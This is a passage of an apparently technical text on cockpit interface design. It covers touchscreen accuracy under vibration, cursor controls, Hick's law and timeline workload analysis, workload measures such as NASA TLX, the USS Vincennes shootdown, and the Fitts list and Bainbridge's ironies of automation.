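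Software may help with dragging. *Mitigation of Biodynamic Feedthrough for Touchscreens on the Flight Deck* describes an experiment with 18 people that measured how cockpit motion passes through the body to the fingertip. The software uses a model of this effect to subtract the involuntary part of a drag. It would not by itself solve the problem of a finger leaving the screen.

### Button size, screen position and support for the hand

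Errors rise steeply as buttons shrink. *Avionic Touchscreen Interaction under Vibration* summarises trials in a real helicopter, where the error rate was 1 per cent for targets 20 mm wide and 47 per cent for 5 mm targets. In the laboratory, Avsar and colleagues found three times as many misses on 15 mm targets as on 20 mm ones. *The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the shortest times and lowest workload with 21 mm targets and the fewest errors with 18 mm ones. A minimum of about 20 mm is therefore a reasonable starting point for a cockpit, and the buttons in the worked case just meet it.

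The position of the screen matters more when the vehicle moves. In the helicopter test, people performed about equally well without vibration on the main instrument panel and on the pedestal, the lower console beside the seat. With vibration, they were faster and more accurate on the pedestal. A designer who tests a layout only in a stationary mock-up could miss this difference.

Coutts, Plant and colleagues (2019), in *Future Technology on the Flight deck*, used a platform that also pitched and rolled. Twenty-six people tapped, dragged and swiped on screens in front, to the side and overhead. Error rates, movement times and workload rose with turbulence, and performance also depended on the screen's position. Practice may not remove the problem. Coutts and colleagues cite a 2012 simulation of military vehicles on unmade roads, in which touchscreen users were inaccurate, had a high workload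 and did not improve with practice.

An aviation standard recommends holding the edge of the screen, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Most participants in *Turbulent Touch* did it without instruction. A 2017 experiment by Hourlier and Servantie reported about half as many errors in strong turbulence when the hand was supported, but only for one part of one task. *Avionic Touchscreen Interaction under Vibration* found no benefit with or without vibration. Its vibration was milder, which may be part of the reason. Its participants also tapped with the thumb when they held the edge and with the index finger when they did not, so the thumb's clumsiness may have offset any gain in steadiness.

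Cockburn and colleagues tried a transparent plastic sheet over the screen, with holes above the buttons. It cut wrong selections of small targets under strong vibration from 10.4 to 2.5 per cent, once the software ignored second taps. But it slowed people down when there was no vibration, and each new screen layout would need a new sheet. They thought raised ridges to hold on to would probably work better.

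### Why fighters keep a slower control

Most fast jets let the pilot control the cursor without letting go of the throttle. This arrangement, called "hands on throttle and stick", first entered service in the early 1960s on the English Electric Lightning. *Performance, Characteristics, and Error Rates of Cursor Control Devices for Aircraft Cockpit* (Thomas, 2017) compared a replica of one such control with four alternatives. The replica was a fingerstick, a small stick on the throttle that senses force and barely moves.

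| Control | Throughput (bits/s) |
|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 3.7 |
| Trackball | 2.1 |
| Trackpad | 2.0 |
| Thumbstick | 1.2 |
| Fingerstick | 0.7 |

The touchscreen was more than five times as fast by this measure, but people made many errors with it on the smallest targets, which were 3.5 mm wide. With targets of 7 and 10.5 mm, its error rate was close to those of the trackball and trackpad.

Thomas tested twelve people, none of them active pilots, on a rig that did not move. Six of them used the touchscreen, and only one of the twelve had ever used such a fingerstick. Similar sticks on a desk reach about 2 bits per second, so a trained pilot with a well-tuned control might do much better than 0.7 bits per second. Thomas suggests that holding the throttle restricts the wrist and forearm, which would slow even an expert.

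The difference would matter to the pilot in the worked case if he or she directed the four aircraft from a fighter instead of a ground station. Thomas's lines, in seconds, are 0.79 + ID/0.81 for the fingerstick and 0.43 + ID/7.59 for the touchscreen, so a 3-bit selection takes 4.5 seconds with the fingerstick and 0.8 seconds with the touchscreen. Making six selections with the fingerstick would add about 22 seconds to each request, increasing it from 30 seconds to 52. Four aircraft would then need 208 seconds of attention in every 202-second cycle, and the pilot would fall steadily behind. This case is pessimistic because a designer would give the common commands their own switches, and Thomas notes that cockpit tasks seldom involve long runs of cursor movement.

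Fighter aircraft keep the slower control because it has advantages that throughput tests on a stationary rig don't measure. Gripping the throttle steadies the hand against vibration and acceleration. The pilot can keep flying while operating the displays, and can find a switch by its shape in the dark or without looking down. A touchscreen requires the pilot to let go of a control, hold up an arm and look at the screen.

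The F-35 has both a touchscreen and physical controls on the throttle and sidestick. The touchscreen measures about 20 by 8 inches and replaces nearly all the switches on the panel. According to Avsar and colleagues, it was meant to make the cockpit easier to use and reduce the pilot's workload in combat. Thomas counts 14 switches and small sticks on the throttle and another 12 on the sidestick, many with distinctive shapes. The throttle's include a thumb-operated cursor control, and pilots still aim weapons mainly with controls of this kind.

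The F-35's screen is so wide that the pilot has little to hold on to when reaching for the middle. Cockburn and colleagues placed their smallest targets near the edge, where people could brace a hand, and expected touch to be much slower and less accurate in the centre. In an earlier study by Avsar and colleagues, pilots also predicted that acceleration and vibration together would make touchscreens harder to use. If these expectations hold, the centre of the screen suits information that the pilot reads, and urgent commands belong on the stick and throttle.

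Physical keys can outperform a touchscreen even in a stationary cockpit. In *Touchscreens for Aircraft Navigation Tasks*, van Zon, Borst and colleagues (2019) tested 14 people in a stationary simulator. Participants typed waypoint names on a physical keypad at 5.20 bits per second with 99 per cent accuracy, dragged a point across a touchscreen map at 3.88 bits per second with 95 per cent accuracy, and turned a heading knob at 1.80 bits per second with 96 per cent accuracy.

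Typing, dragging and turning are different tasks, so these figures cannot be used to rank the devices in general. The participants also found the keys before they began to type, and in ordinary use searching for them would remove some of the keypad's advantage. One left-handed participant, using the right hand, was 70 per cent accurate on the touchscreen and 99 per cent on the keypad. This is only one case, but which hand a pilot can use often depends on the seat, so testers should include left-handed people.

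Touch is also a poor way to fly the aircraft itself. Korek (2023) compared a touchscreen with a sidestick and a gamepad as flight controls in a simulator. People did worse with the touchscreen, whether or not they had flying experience, and Korek judged it not yet viable for this purpose.

### Gloves, voice, head and eyes

Gloves make the fingertip wider and duller, so they raise the minimum size of a touch target. A test with bare hands is therefore a poor guide to how a gloved crew will manage on a touchscreen. Thomas expects gloves to make force-sensing sticks harder to use too, although they may damp some of the finger's tremor. Trackballs seem to tolerate gloves. In a 2018 experiment by Letsu-Dake and colleagues, summarised in *Avionic Touchscreen Interaction under Vibration*, people used one in heavy turbulence with error rates between 2 and 6 per cent, even with gloves and the weaker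 hand, but they were slow, at 0.7 to 1.4 bits per second.

Voice input lets pilots keep their hands on the controls. Thomas cites experiments from the 1990s by Liggett and colleagues in which people designated targets fastest by touch, more slowly with a cursor stick and most slowly by voice. They made the most errors with the stick. A NASA simulation study, *Three input concepts for flight crew interaction*, compared voice with touch and a thumb-operated trackball on a large cockpit display, and no method was best overall. Speech recognition has improved since those experiments, but saying a command still takes time. Voice works better for commands with fixed names, such as changing a radio channel, than for picking out one of several unnamed vehicles on a road. Designers should test it with cockpit noise and with the strained breathing of a pilot under high g.

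Aiming with the head or eyes also frees the hands. Head pointing produced fewer errors than eye pointing in the tests by Sultana and colleagues in the previous section, but those tests did not involve acceleration, and head pointing could lose this advantage in a turning aircraft. If a head and helmet together weigh 6 kg, at 3 g the neck has to support the equivalent of 18 kg. Moving the eyes takes far less effort. But vibration blurs what the pilot sees and can shift a helmet and its eye tracker relative to the face. Thomas notes that a helmet-mounted display reduces the blur because it moves with the head.

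Confirming a command by gaze would still risk selecting whatever the operator happens to look at (the Midas touch problem). A sensible combination to test is pointing with the head or eyes and confirming with a switch on the throttle or stick, which avoids this problem and requires no aimed hand movement.

### Matching the control to the conditions

The choices below are a starting point for tests with the real crew, seat and gloves. The evidence is strongest for vibration and weaker for acceleration. The advice on head and eye aiming in flight is extrapolated from experiments with people at rest.

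| Condition or task | Control to try first | Control to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station that does not move | Mouse, or touchscreen with buttons of about 20 mm | Fingerstick |
| Moderate vibration, large targets | Touchscreen, placed low and close to the operator | On-screen sliders and dials |
| Strong vibration, small or crowded targets | Trackball | Touchscreen |
| Moving and enlarging a map | Touchscreen | Trackball |
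| Entering numbers or names | Physical keys, or a touch keypad with large keys | Trackball or rotary knob |
| Turns up to about 2 g | Touchscreen with enlarged buttons, for short tasks | Long tasks with an outstretched arm |
| Turns approaching 3 g or more | Switches and thumbstick on the throttle and stick | Fixed touchscreen |
| Eyes outside the cockpit, or darkness | Switches that differ in shape; voice for named commands | Touchscreen |
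| Steering the aircraft | Sidestick | Touchscreen |
| Aiming with the head or eyes | Head or gaze to point, physical switch to confirm | Confirmation by looking |

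## Adding up the time to notice, choose and switch, and measuring workload

The right control shortens the pilot's finger movements, but those movements take only about 3 of the 30 seconds each request needs. In the other 27, the pilot notices the request, finds the right aircraft on the screen, studies the picture, decides, and checks that the command went through. Estimates for these steps are rougher than those from Fitts' law, but a designer who leaves them out will badly underestimate the total time.

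### Choosing among known options

In the early 1950s the British psychologist William Edmund Hick sat in front of ten lamps with his fingers on ten Morse keys. Every five seconds one lamp lit up, and he pressed the key that belonged to it. His reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use. In 1953 the American psychologist Ray Hyman found the same pattern when he made some signals more frequent than others, so what mattered was uncertainty about the next signal. The result is the Hick–Hyman law:

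T = a + b × H

T is the time to choose, a and b are constants that come from experiment, and H is the uncertainty in bits. For n equally likely options, H = log₂(n). Hick instead used log₂(n + 1), which allows for the possibility that no lamp lights up. For options with different probabilities p, H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p).

Hick's slope was about 200 ms per bit. At that rate, going from four equally likely lamps to eight raises H from 2 to 3 bits and adds 200 ms to the average response. If one of four lamps lights up 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, H is 1.36 bits, and the average response is about 130 ms faster than with four equally likely lamps.

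In *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (HCI is human-computer interaction), Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020) review the conditions under which the law holds. The law describes simple, already learned responses over a range of about 1 to 4 bits. The slope falls almost to zero when the response matches the signal, as when people read a digit aloud or press the key that vibrates under a finger. Practice also reduces the slope, and in one experiment two months of it cut the slope from 73 to 23 ms per bit. Liu and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people selected highlighted commands on a screen, and found slopes of only 4 to 32 ms per bit. Even at 32 ms per bit, going from 4 commands to 32 would add less than a tenth of a second.

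Liu and colleagues show that the law is a reason to keep a long menu on one page, although design guides cite it as a reason to split long menus into short ones. Choosing among 32 items on one page takes a + 5b. Sorting them into four categories of eight requires a 2-bit choice and then a 3-bit choice, which together take 2a + 5b, so the split adds a without reducing the 5b.

Categories can still help, for a reason unrelated to Hick's law. Someone who reads an unfamiliar list of 32 entries one by one looks at 16.5 on average to find the right one. With four categories, the average is 2.5 headings and then 4.5 entries, or 7 in all. At a quarter of a second per entry (an invented figure), the search time falls from 4.1 to 1.8 seconds, which saves much more time than the extra touch takes. Once the pilot knows where each command is, searching takes almost no time and the single page is faster.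 Crews who use the same screen for months therefore benefit more from fixed command positions than from short menus.

The pilot in the worked case can approve, change or reject a recommendation. Three equally likely options amount to 1.58 bits of information, or about 0.3 seconds at Hick's slope. Deciding whether the picture shows a lorry or a missile launcher takes far longer. Hick's law cannot predict how long, because that depends on the evidence rather than the number of options.

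### Finding, switching and doing two things at once

The time an operator takes to find a red symbol among green ones hardly depends on how many green ones there are. A red square among red circles and green squares has no single feature that sets it apart, so the operator has to search for it. In laboratory experiments on such displays, each extra symbol typically adds 20 to 30 ms to the search time. It adds roughly twice as much when the target is absent, because the searcher has to check the whole display.

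A designer can use this by reserving one colour for aircraft that are waiting for an answer, but the benefit disappears if routine information shares that colour. A supervisor also spends much of the day confirming that nothing is wrong, which is the slow kind of search. A single indicator that lights up when any aircraft needs help saves the pilot from checking all four, if it is reliable. A tone can help further because the pilot can notice it without looking at the screen.

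Switching between tasks also takes time. In experiments that Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published in 1995, people alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits. They were slower on the first item after each switch, usually by a fraction of a second, and having time to prepare shortened the delay but did not eliminate it. Returning to an interrupted job is slower still, because the person has to remember where it stood. When the pilot returns to the third aircraft after dealing with the first, a short note of what the third was searching for and what has changed can save several seconds.

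Some tasks overlap more easily than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens explained this with multiple-resource theory, which he developed from around 1980. In place of one pool of attention, Wickens proposed several, separated along three main lines:

- perceiving and thinking, as against responding
- spatial material such as maps, as against verbal material such as messages
- sight, as against hearing

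Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pools. A pilot watching a video has to look away to read a fuel report, but can often keep watching while listening to one.

Presenting information by sound instead of on a second screen helps less when the two screens would be close together, because part of the advantage is that the pilot does not have to look back and forth between them. A spoken message also interrupts whatever the pilot is doing, and the pilot cannot glance back at it. If both tasks need hard thought, the pilot still has to think about one at a time.

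### A timeline for one request

The 30 seconds for one request can be divided into steps. This split is invented, like the other figures in the worked case, but it matches the totals already given.

| Step | What the pilot does | Time (s) | On the touchscreen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the alert and leaves the previous task | 2 | No |
| Find | Locates the aircraft and the right buttons | 3 | Yes |
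| Read | Studies the picture and the recommendation | 12 | No |
| Choose | Decides to approve, change or reject | 6 | No |
| Point | Moves the finger for six touches | 3 | Yes |
| Confirm | Waits for the screen and checks the result | 4 | Yes |
| Total | | 30 | 10 |

Timeline analysis divides the time that tasks require by the time available. Each aircraft flies unattended for 150 seconds and then makes a request that takes the pilot 30 seconds, so four aircraft need 120 seconds of attention in each 180-second cycle, or 67 per cent of the pilot's time. Doubling the width of every button saves about 0.8 seconds per request and shortens the cycle by the same amount, which lowers the workload to 65 per cent. If finger movements took no time, four aircraft would need 4 × 27 = 108 seconds in each 177-second cycle, or 61 per cent. A clearer picture that cut reading from 12 seconds to 8 would leave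 4 × 26 = 104 seconds of work in each 176-second cycle, or 59 per cent. A designer with a limited budget should therefore probably improve the picture before the buttons.

The average also hides peaks in workload. If two aircraft call together and each needs an answer within 45 seconds, the pilot has 60 seconds of work to do in 45 seconds. That is a load of 133 per cent, although the average over the cycle is still 67 per cent. A useful timeline therefore divides the cycle into short windows and shows the highest load as well as the mean.

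### Task-network models and the 70 to 80 per cent rule

A real crew has hundreds of tasks, many of which overlap or depend on chance. The US Army uses a program called IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, to add up the times for all of them. The analyst breaks a mission into a network of tasks and gives each one an operator, a range of possible durations and the probabilities of the tasks that may follow it. The program then simulates the mission many times and shows when each person's tasks pile up.

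Time alone does not show how demanding a task is, so the analyst also rates the visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor effort it needs. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) traces these four components to a scheme by McCracken and Aldrich. Mitchell later split the psychomotor component into speech and movement. When tasks overlap, the analyst adds their ratings within each component, which applies a simple version of multiple-resource theory. For example, if reading a message rates 5 on a visual scale that ends at 7, and following a moving symbol rates 4, doing both at once totals 9, which the analyst would treat as overload. If the pilot hears the message instead, the visual total stays at 4 and the listening counts on the auditory scale.

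Kennedy (2005) used IMPRINT in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*. The Army was planning eight types of crewed ground vehicle whose automation was supposed to take over many of the crew's tasks. Kennedy simulated a set of crew functions, first with the baseline design and then with a proposed division of work between crew and automation. He compared the two statistically but cautioned against giving the results too much weight. More runs make a simulation's averages more precise, but they don't make the analyst's estimates of task times and ratings more accurate. The model also leaves out whatever the analyst did not think of, such as the extra work of checking a machine that is sometimes wrong.

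Analysts often call an operator overloaded once tasks occupy 70 to 80 per cent of the available time, though no single decisive experiment established this range. Writers usually trace the 80 per cent figure to timeline analyses of airliner cockpits, which Parks and Boucek described in 1989. They usually trace the 70 per cent figure to David Schmidt's 1978 study, which treated air traffic controllers' work as a queueing problem.

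Queueing theory shows why trouble begins well before 100 per cent. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

wait = service time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. With a service time of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70 per cent, 120 seconds at 80 per cent and 270 seconds at 90 per cent. Four aircraft would wait less than this, because an aircraft that is already waiting does not send another request.

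The curve does not bend sharply at 70 or 80 per cent. A crew whose requests can wait ten minutes may cope at 85 per cent, while one that has to answer within 20 seconds may fail at 50. Exceeding the threshold is a reasonable warning that a design needs testing, but being below it, at 67 per cent for example, does not show that a pilot is safe.

### Asking operators how hard they worked

A timeline predicts workload, and someone still has to check the prediction on real operators. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales:

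- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure
- performance, from good to poor
- effort
- frustration

In the original version, the operator also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is picked becomes its weight. Suppose the pilot gives ratings of 70, 10, 80, 40, 60 and 30 in the order above, with weights of 4, 0, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The weighted score is 950/15, or about 63. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average, which for the same ratings is about 48. Two studies that report "the TLX score" may therefore not be comparable. In 2006, Hart reviewed 20 years of use and found no consistent advantage for either version in the studies that had compared them.

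Critics object to adding the ratings together. A step from 20 to 30 may not mean the same to an operator as a step from 70 to 80, and a point of frustration is not obviously equal to a point of physical demand. In 2023 Matthew Bolton and colleagues argued on these grounds that the combined score is mathematically meaningless. Others complain that the index does not measure any clearly defined concept of workload. There are also practical problems. A high number on the performance scale means poor performance, and some people fill it in backwards. Because people rate the task afterwards, a frantic 30 seconds in a quiet hour may hardly affect their ratings.

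The objection to the combined score is sound, but the six separate ratings are still usable. A designer can compare two interfaces by having the same pilots try both and checking whether most of them report more time pressure with one. No TLX score marks the point at which operators in general become overloaded, so "a TLX below 50" is a poor contract requirement.

### Secondary tasks, hearts, eyes and voices

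Another method is to give the operator an extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. However, the extra job can disturb the main one, and operators may ignore it. It also has to compete for the mental resource that testers want to measure. According to Wickens's theory, a pilot whose eyes are overloaded may still do well on a spoken task. Testers can reduce the disturbance by using a job that is already part of the work, such as answering routine radio calls.

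Researchers can measure workload from bodily signals without giving the operator an extra task or asking questions. *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming* (Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell, 2022) describes a project in which an AI agent flew a pilot's own jet while the pilot directed up to four uncrewed aircraft against simulated cruise missiles. Software converted the pilot's heart signal into a workload score from 1 to 10. The researchers treated 1 to 3 as too little work, 4 to 6 as the best range and 7 to 10 as too much.

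Heart rate also rises with heat, fear, exertion and acceleration, all common in military aircraft, and it responds slowly. In an experiment that Fortune and colleagues used, each level of workload lasted five minutes to give the bodily signals time to respond. A burst of two requests in 45 seconds could end before the score changed.

Cameras can track a pilot's pupil size and gaze. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they change far more with the brightness of the scene, so pupil size is hard to interpret in a cockpit in daylight. Gaze direction shows what a pilot looked at and for how long, but not whether the pilot understood it.

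Workload also changes the voice. Fortune and colleagues built software that estimates speech workload during a task, so that a system could adapt to the operator. It uses the loudness, pitch, speaking rate and amount of speech in five-second stretches of sound. Because it covers only the work of speaking, it returns zero when nobody speaks, even if the operator has fallen silent from overload. The researchers also trained it on labels from IMPRINT, so close agreement with those labels would show that the software can reproduce the model's estimates, but not that the estimates are correct. Noise is also a problem in the air. In the project by Dideriksen and colleagues, software transcribed speech with 90 per cent accuracy in good conditions and 72 per cent through an oxygen mask and a noisy radio.

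Workload ratings and performance can diverge without either being wrong, a pattern Yei-Yu Yeh and Wickens examined in 1988. An operator who tries harder may keep performance steady while reporting a higher workload, so performance alone doesn't show how close the operator is to the limit. An operator who gives up on part of the job may report less workload and perform worse. A bored supervisor can report almost no workload and still miss an important alarm.

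Combining the measures into one number hides these differences. Dideriksen and colleagues calculate "workload efficiency" by adding 4 to the performance score and subtracting the workload score. A performance of 8 with a workload of 6 gives the same result as a performance of 5 with a workload of 3, although the first pilot is close to overload and the second is doing a mediocre job with time to spare. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) advises the US Army to use several complementary measures: results, how people reached them, the participants' own assessments, and bodily signals. Keeping the measures separate lets a tester see when they conflict and investigate why.

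### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and weapons control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

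The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. In that time his crew had to gather information on the aircraft's identity, height and route from separate places.

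Aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight. An operator who checked its identity had set his equipment to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. This area did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, so he had to move it by hand as the airliner flew on. His equipment briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground and traveled unusually far because of the weather. The ship's main computer never linked that code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and someone labeled the track "F-14" on a large screen.

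The captain and his senior officers had four such screens, each 42 inches square, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. To see the altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft and look at a small read-out on a console. The read-out showed only a number, so the officer had to compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, but in the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported over the voice circuit that it was descending. Several others later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

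One of the large screens showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was 3 or 4 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers treated that distance as evidence against its being an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the centre line.

The system also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data for a different aircraft 110 miles away. Later analysts have suggested that such a mix-up could explain the reports of a descent, but nobody has proved it.

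Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and relied on his officers to tell him about the aircraft. Under multiple-resource theory, this would be a good arrangement, because he could watch one fight while listening to reports of the other. But the voice circuits were so busy that the crew struggled to pass information. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

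The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He pointed out that Rogers's air-defence adviser could have disproved it by glancing at the read-out in front of him. Crist attributed the false reports to stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack make the data fit that expectation. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warning, and Rogers had very little time. Even so, Crowe asked for more "human engineering" of the Aegis displays. He wanted the vital data separated from the rest and placed on the large screens, and suggested marking aircraft there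 as ascending or descending.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The press had already reached a similar conclusion from leaks, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But "worked as designed" is a weak defence of a design that kept altitude off the main screens and required an operator to move a setting by hand during a battle.

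The interface explains the false F-14 identification well, if the code did come from an aircraft on the ground. It also explains why the errors in the descent reports were hard to catch. It does not explain why several people remembered 7,800 feet when the tapes show that the system held about 12,000. The tapes also could not show what Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their own consoles. A better display would have made the mistake easier to notice, but a crew that already believed the aircraft was an F-14 might still have missed it. The error persisted after the battle. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe's first public account described the airliner as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

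### The Navy's decision-support experiments

The shootdown led the US Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which ran through much of the 1990s. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the fight. The display plotted each aircraft's recent height and distance, so a climb appeared as a rising line and nobody had to remember earlier numbers. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, and drew attention to the tracks that most needed a decision.

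Pairs of experienced officers worked through simulated encounters with and without the new display. With it, they asked fewer questions to establish basic facts, better understood the important tracks and were more likely to take defensive action in time. These are the improvements one would hope for after the Vincennes, partly because fewer questions mean less traffic on the voice circuits.

The evidence is limited because only a few teams took part, the display's developers also tested it, and officers in a simulator know that no real missile is coming. The researchers tested the parts of the display together, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from the altitude history and how much from the list of evidence. The list is also harder to get right, because software that selects the evidence can mislead an officer who has no time to check the rest.

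## Deciding what to hand to the machine, and counting the work that remains

The Navy's prototype changed what the officers saw but left the decisions to them. Designers more often try to cut workload by giving a whole task to the machine. Subtracting that task's time from the operator's total usually overestimates the saving, because somebody has to set up the machine and check its work, and the operator's remaining tasks may take longer than before.

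### What people and machines do better

The best-known method for dividing the work is a list of eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. It appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report that Paul Fitts edited. Its two columns are separate lists, so entries in the same row are not pairs.

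| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
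| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers turned the Fitts list into a rule that each task should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Under that rule, the software in the worked case searches the hours of video and the pilot judges the doubtful vehicle.

The left-hand column is now badly out of date. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) already named chess, face recognition and lip-reading as tasks that computers did better than people in some conditions, and machines have taken over more of the column since. Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do.

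In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan made a deeper objection, that to compare a person with a machine, designers have to describe the person's work in a machine's terms. Anyone who can do that exactly can also build a machine to do the work, so the comparison always leads designers to remove the person. Jordan thought they should instead treat people and machines as complementary and ask how the two could do a task together. Fitts had seen the same paradox a year earlier, and by then he was calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

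Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and rejected the whole idea of dividing tasks between people and machines, which they said depends on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. If software starts to label radar tracks, for example, the operator no longer has to work out each label but now has to learn when the software is wrong. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how to make the machine a good team player.

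De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts' list as a theory of what people automate rather than a method for designing a system. It does well as a theory because designers do hand over routine tasks first, for speed, power, precision and cost. The rival theories of teamwork are hard to test, and they don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Dodou also note that the 1951 report contains many of the warnings that critics say it missed. It advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill.

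De Winter and Dodou accept, though, that the warnings are in the report and not in the eleven statements. The list can suggest which tasks a machine might do, but it contains nothing about the job left to the operator, so a designer who uses only the list still has to work out what that job involves.

### Bainbridge's argument, premise by premise

The classic account of the work that automation leaves to people is Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper that reports no experiment of its own. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. The argument has five premises, some with better evidence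 than others.

Bainbridge begins with designers, who automate whatever they can because they regard the operator as unreliable. But designers also make mistakes, which they build into the machine, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. This fairly describes much engineering. Hawley and colleagues trace the practice to a rule they credit to Alphonse Chapanis in 1970, "Let the machine do it", and note that it leaves people with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to Bainbridge's own profession, which also tends to treat human variability as a fault to control. Yet training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people did not adapt them.

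But the tasks left to the operator are not always the hard ones. The US Air Force fits some fighters with a system that takes over the controls and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report that it has saved several lives. Pulling up in the last second or two is one of the hardest tasks in flying, especially for a disoriented pilot, and it is impossible for an unconscious one.

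Bainbridge's second premise is that the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has designed as a job. Hawley and colleagues describe two ways such a job can fail. It may demand too much or too little of the operator, or its parts may not fit together. An operator who only confirms identities, resets a sensor and clears alarms cannot form a picture of the whole battle. Hawley and colleagues, following Kantowitz and Sorkin, consider this fault harder to spot than overload. A designer can avoid it by leaving the operator a complete activity, such as everything to do with one sector of the sky, even when the machine could do parts of it.

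Monitoring is the next task that remains. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, in which people watched a blank clock face. The hand moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. The watchers missed roughly 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second, and they got only slightly worse after that. Their performance did decline, but Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" is too strong, because they still caught nearly three jumps in four. That miss rate would still be unacceptable for a weapon that may misclassify a friendly aircraft.

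Her usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then it is unclear who would notice if the alarm failed. Requiring the operator to keep a log helps less than expected, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Monitoring also has a logical difficulty. Designers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it is if checking means repeating the computer's work in real time. But many answers are easier to check than to produce. A pilot can confirm in seconds that a picture shows a lorry, even if finding the lorry meant searching hours of video. The objection applies fully only where the operator has no independent evidence or no time to examine it.

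The fourth premise is that skill and knowledge fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, the expert may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it. She worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody could replace.

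Later studies support Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't use, though some skills seem to last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without the computer's map. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had been using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the doctors began using AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in patients or caseload may explain part of the fall.

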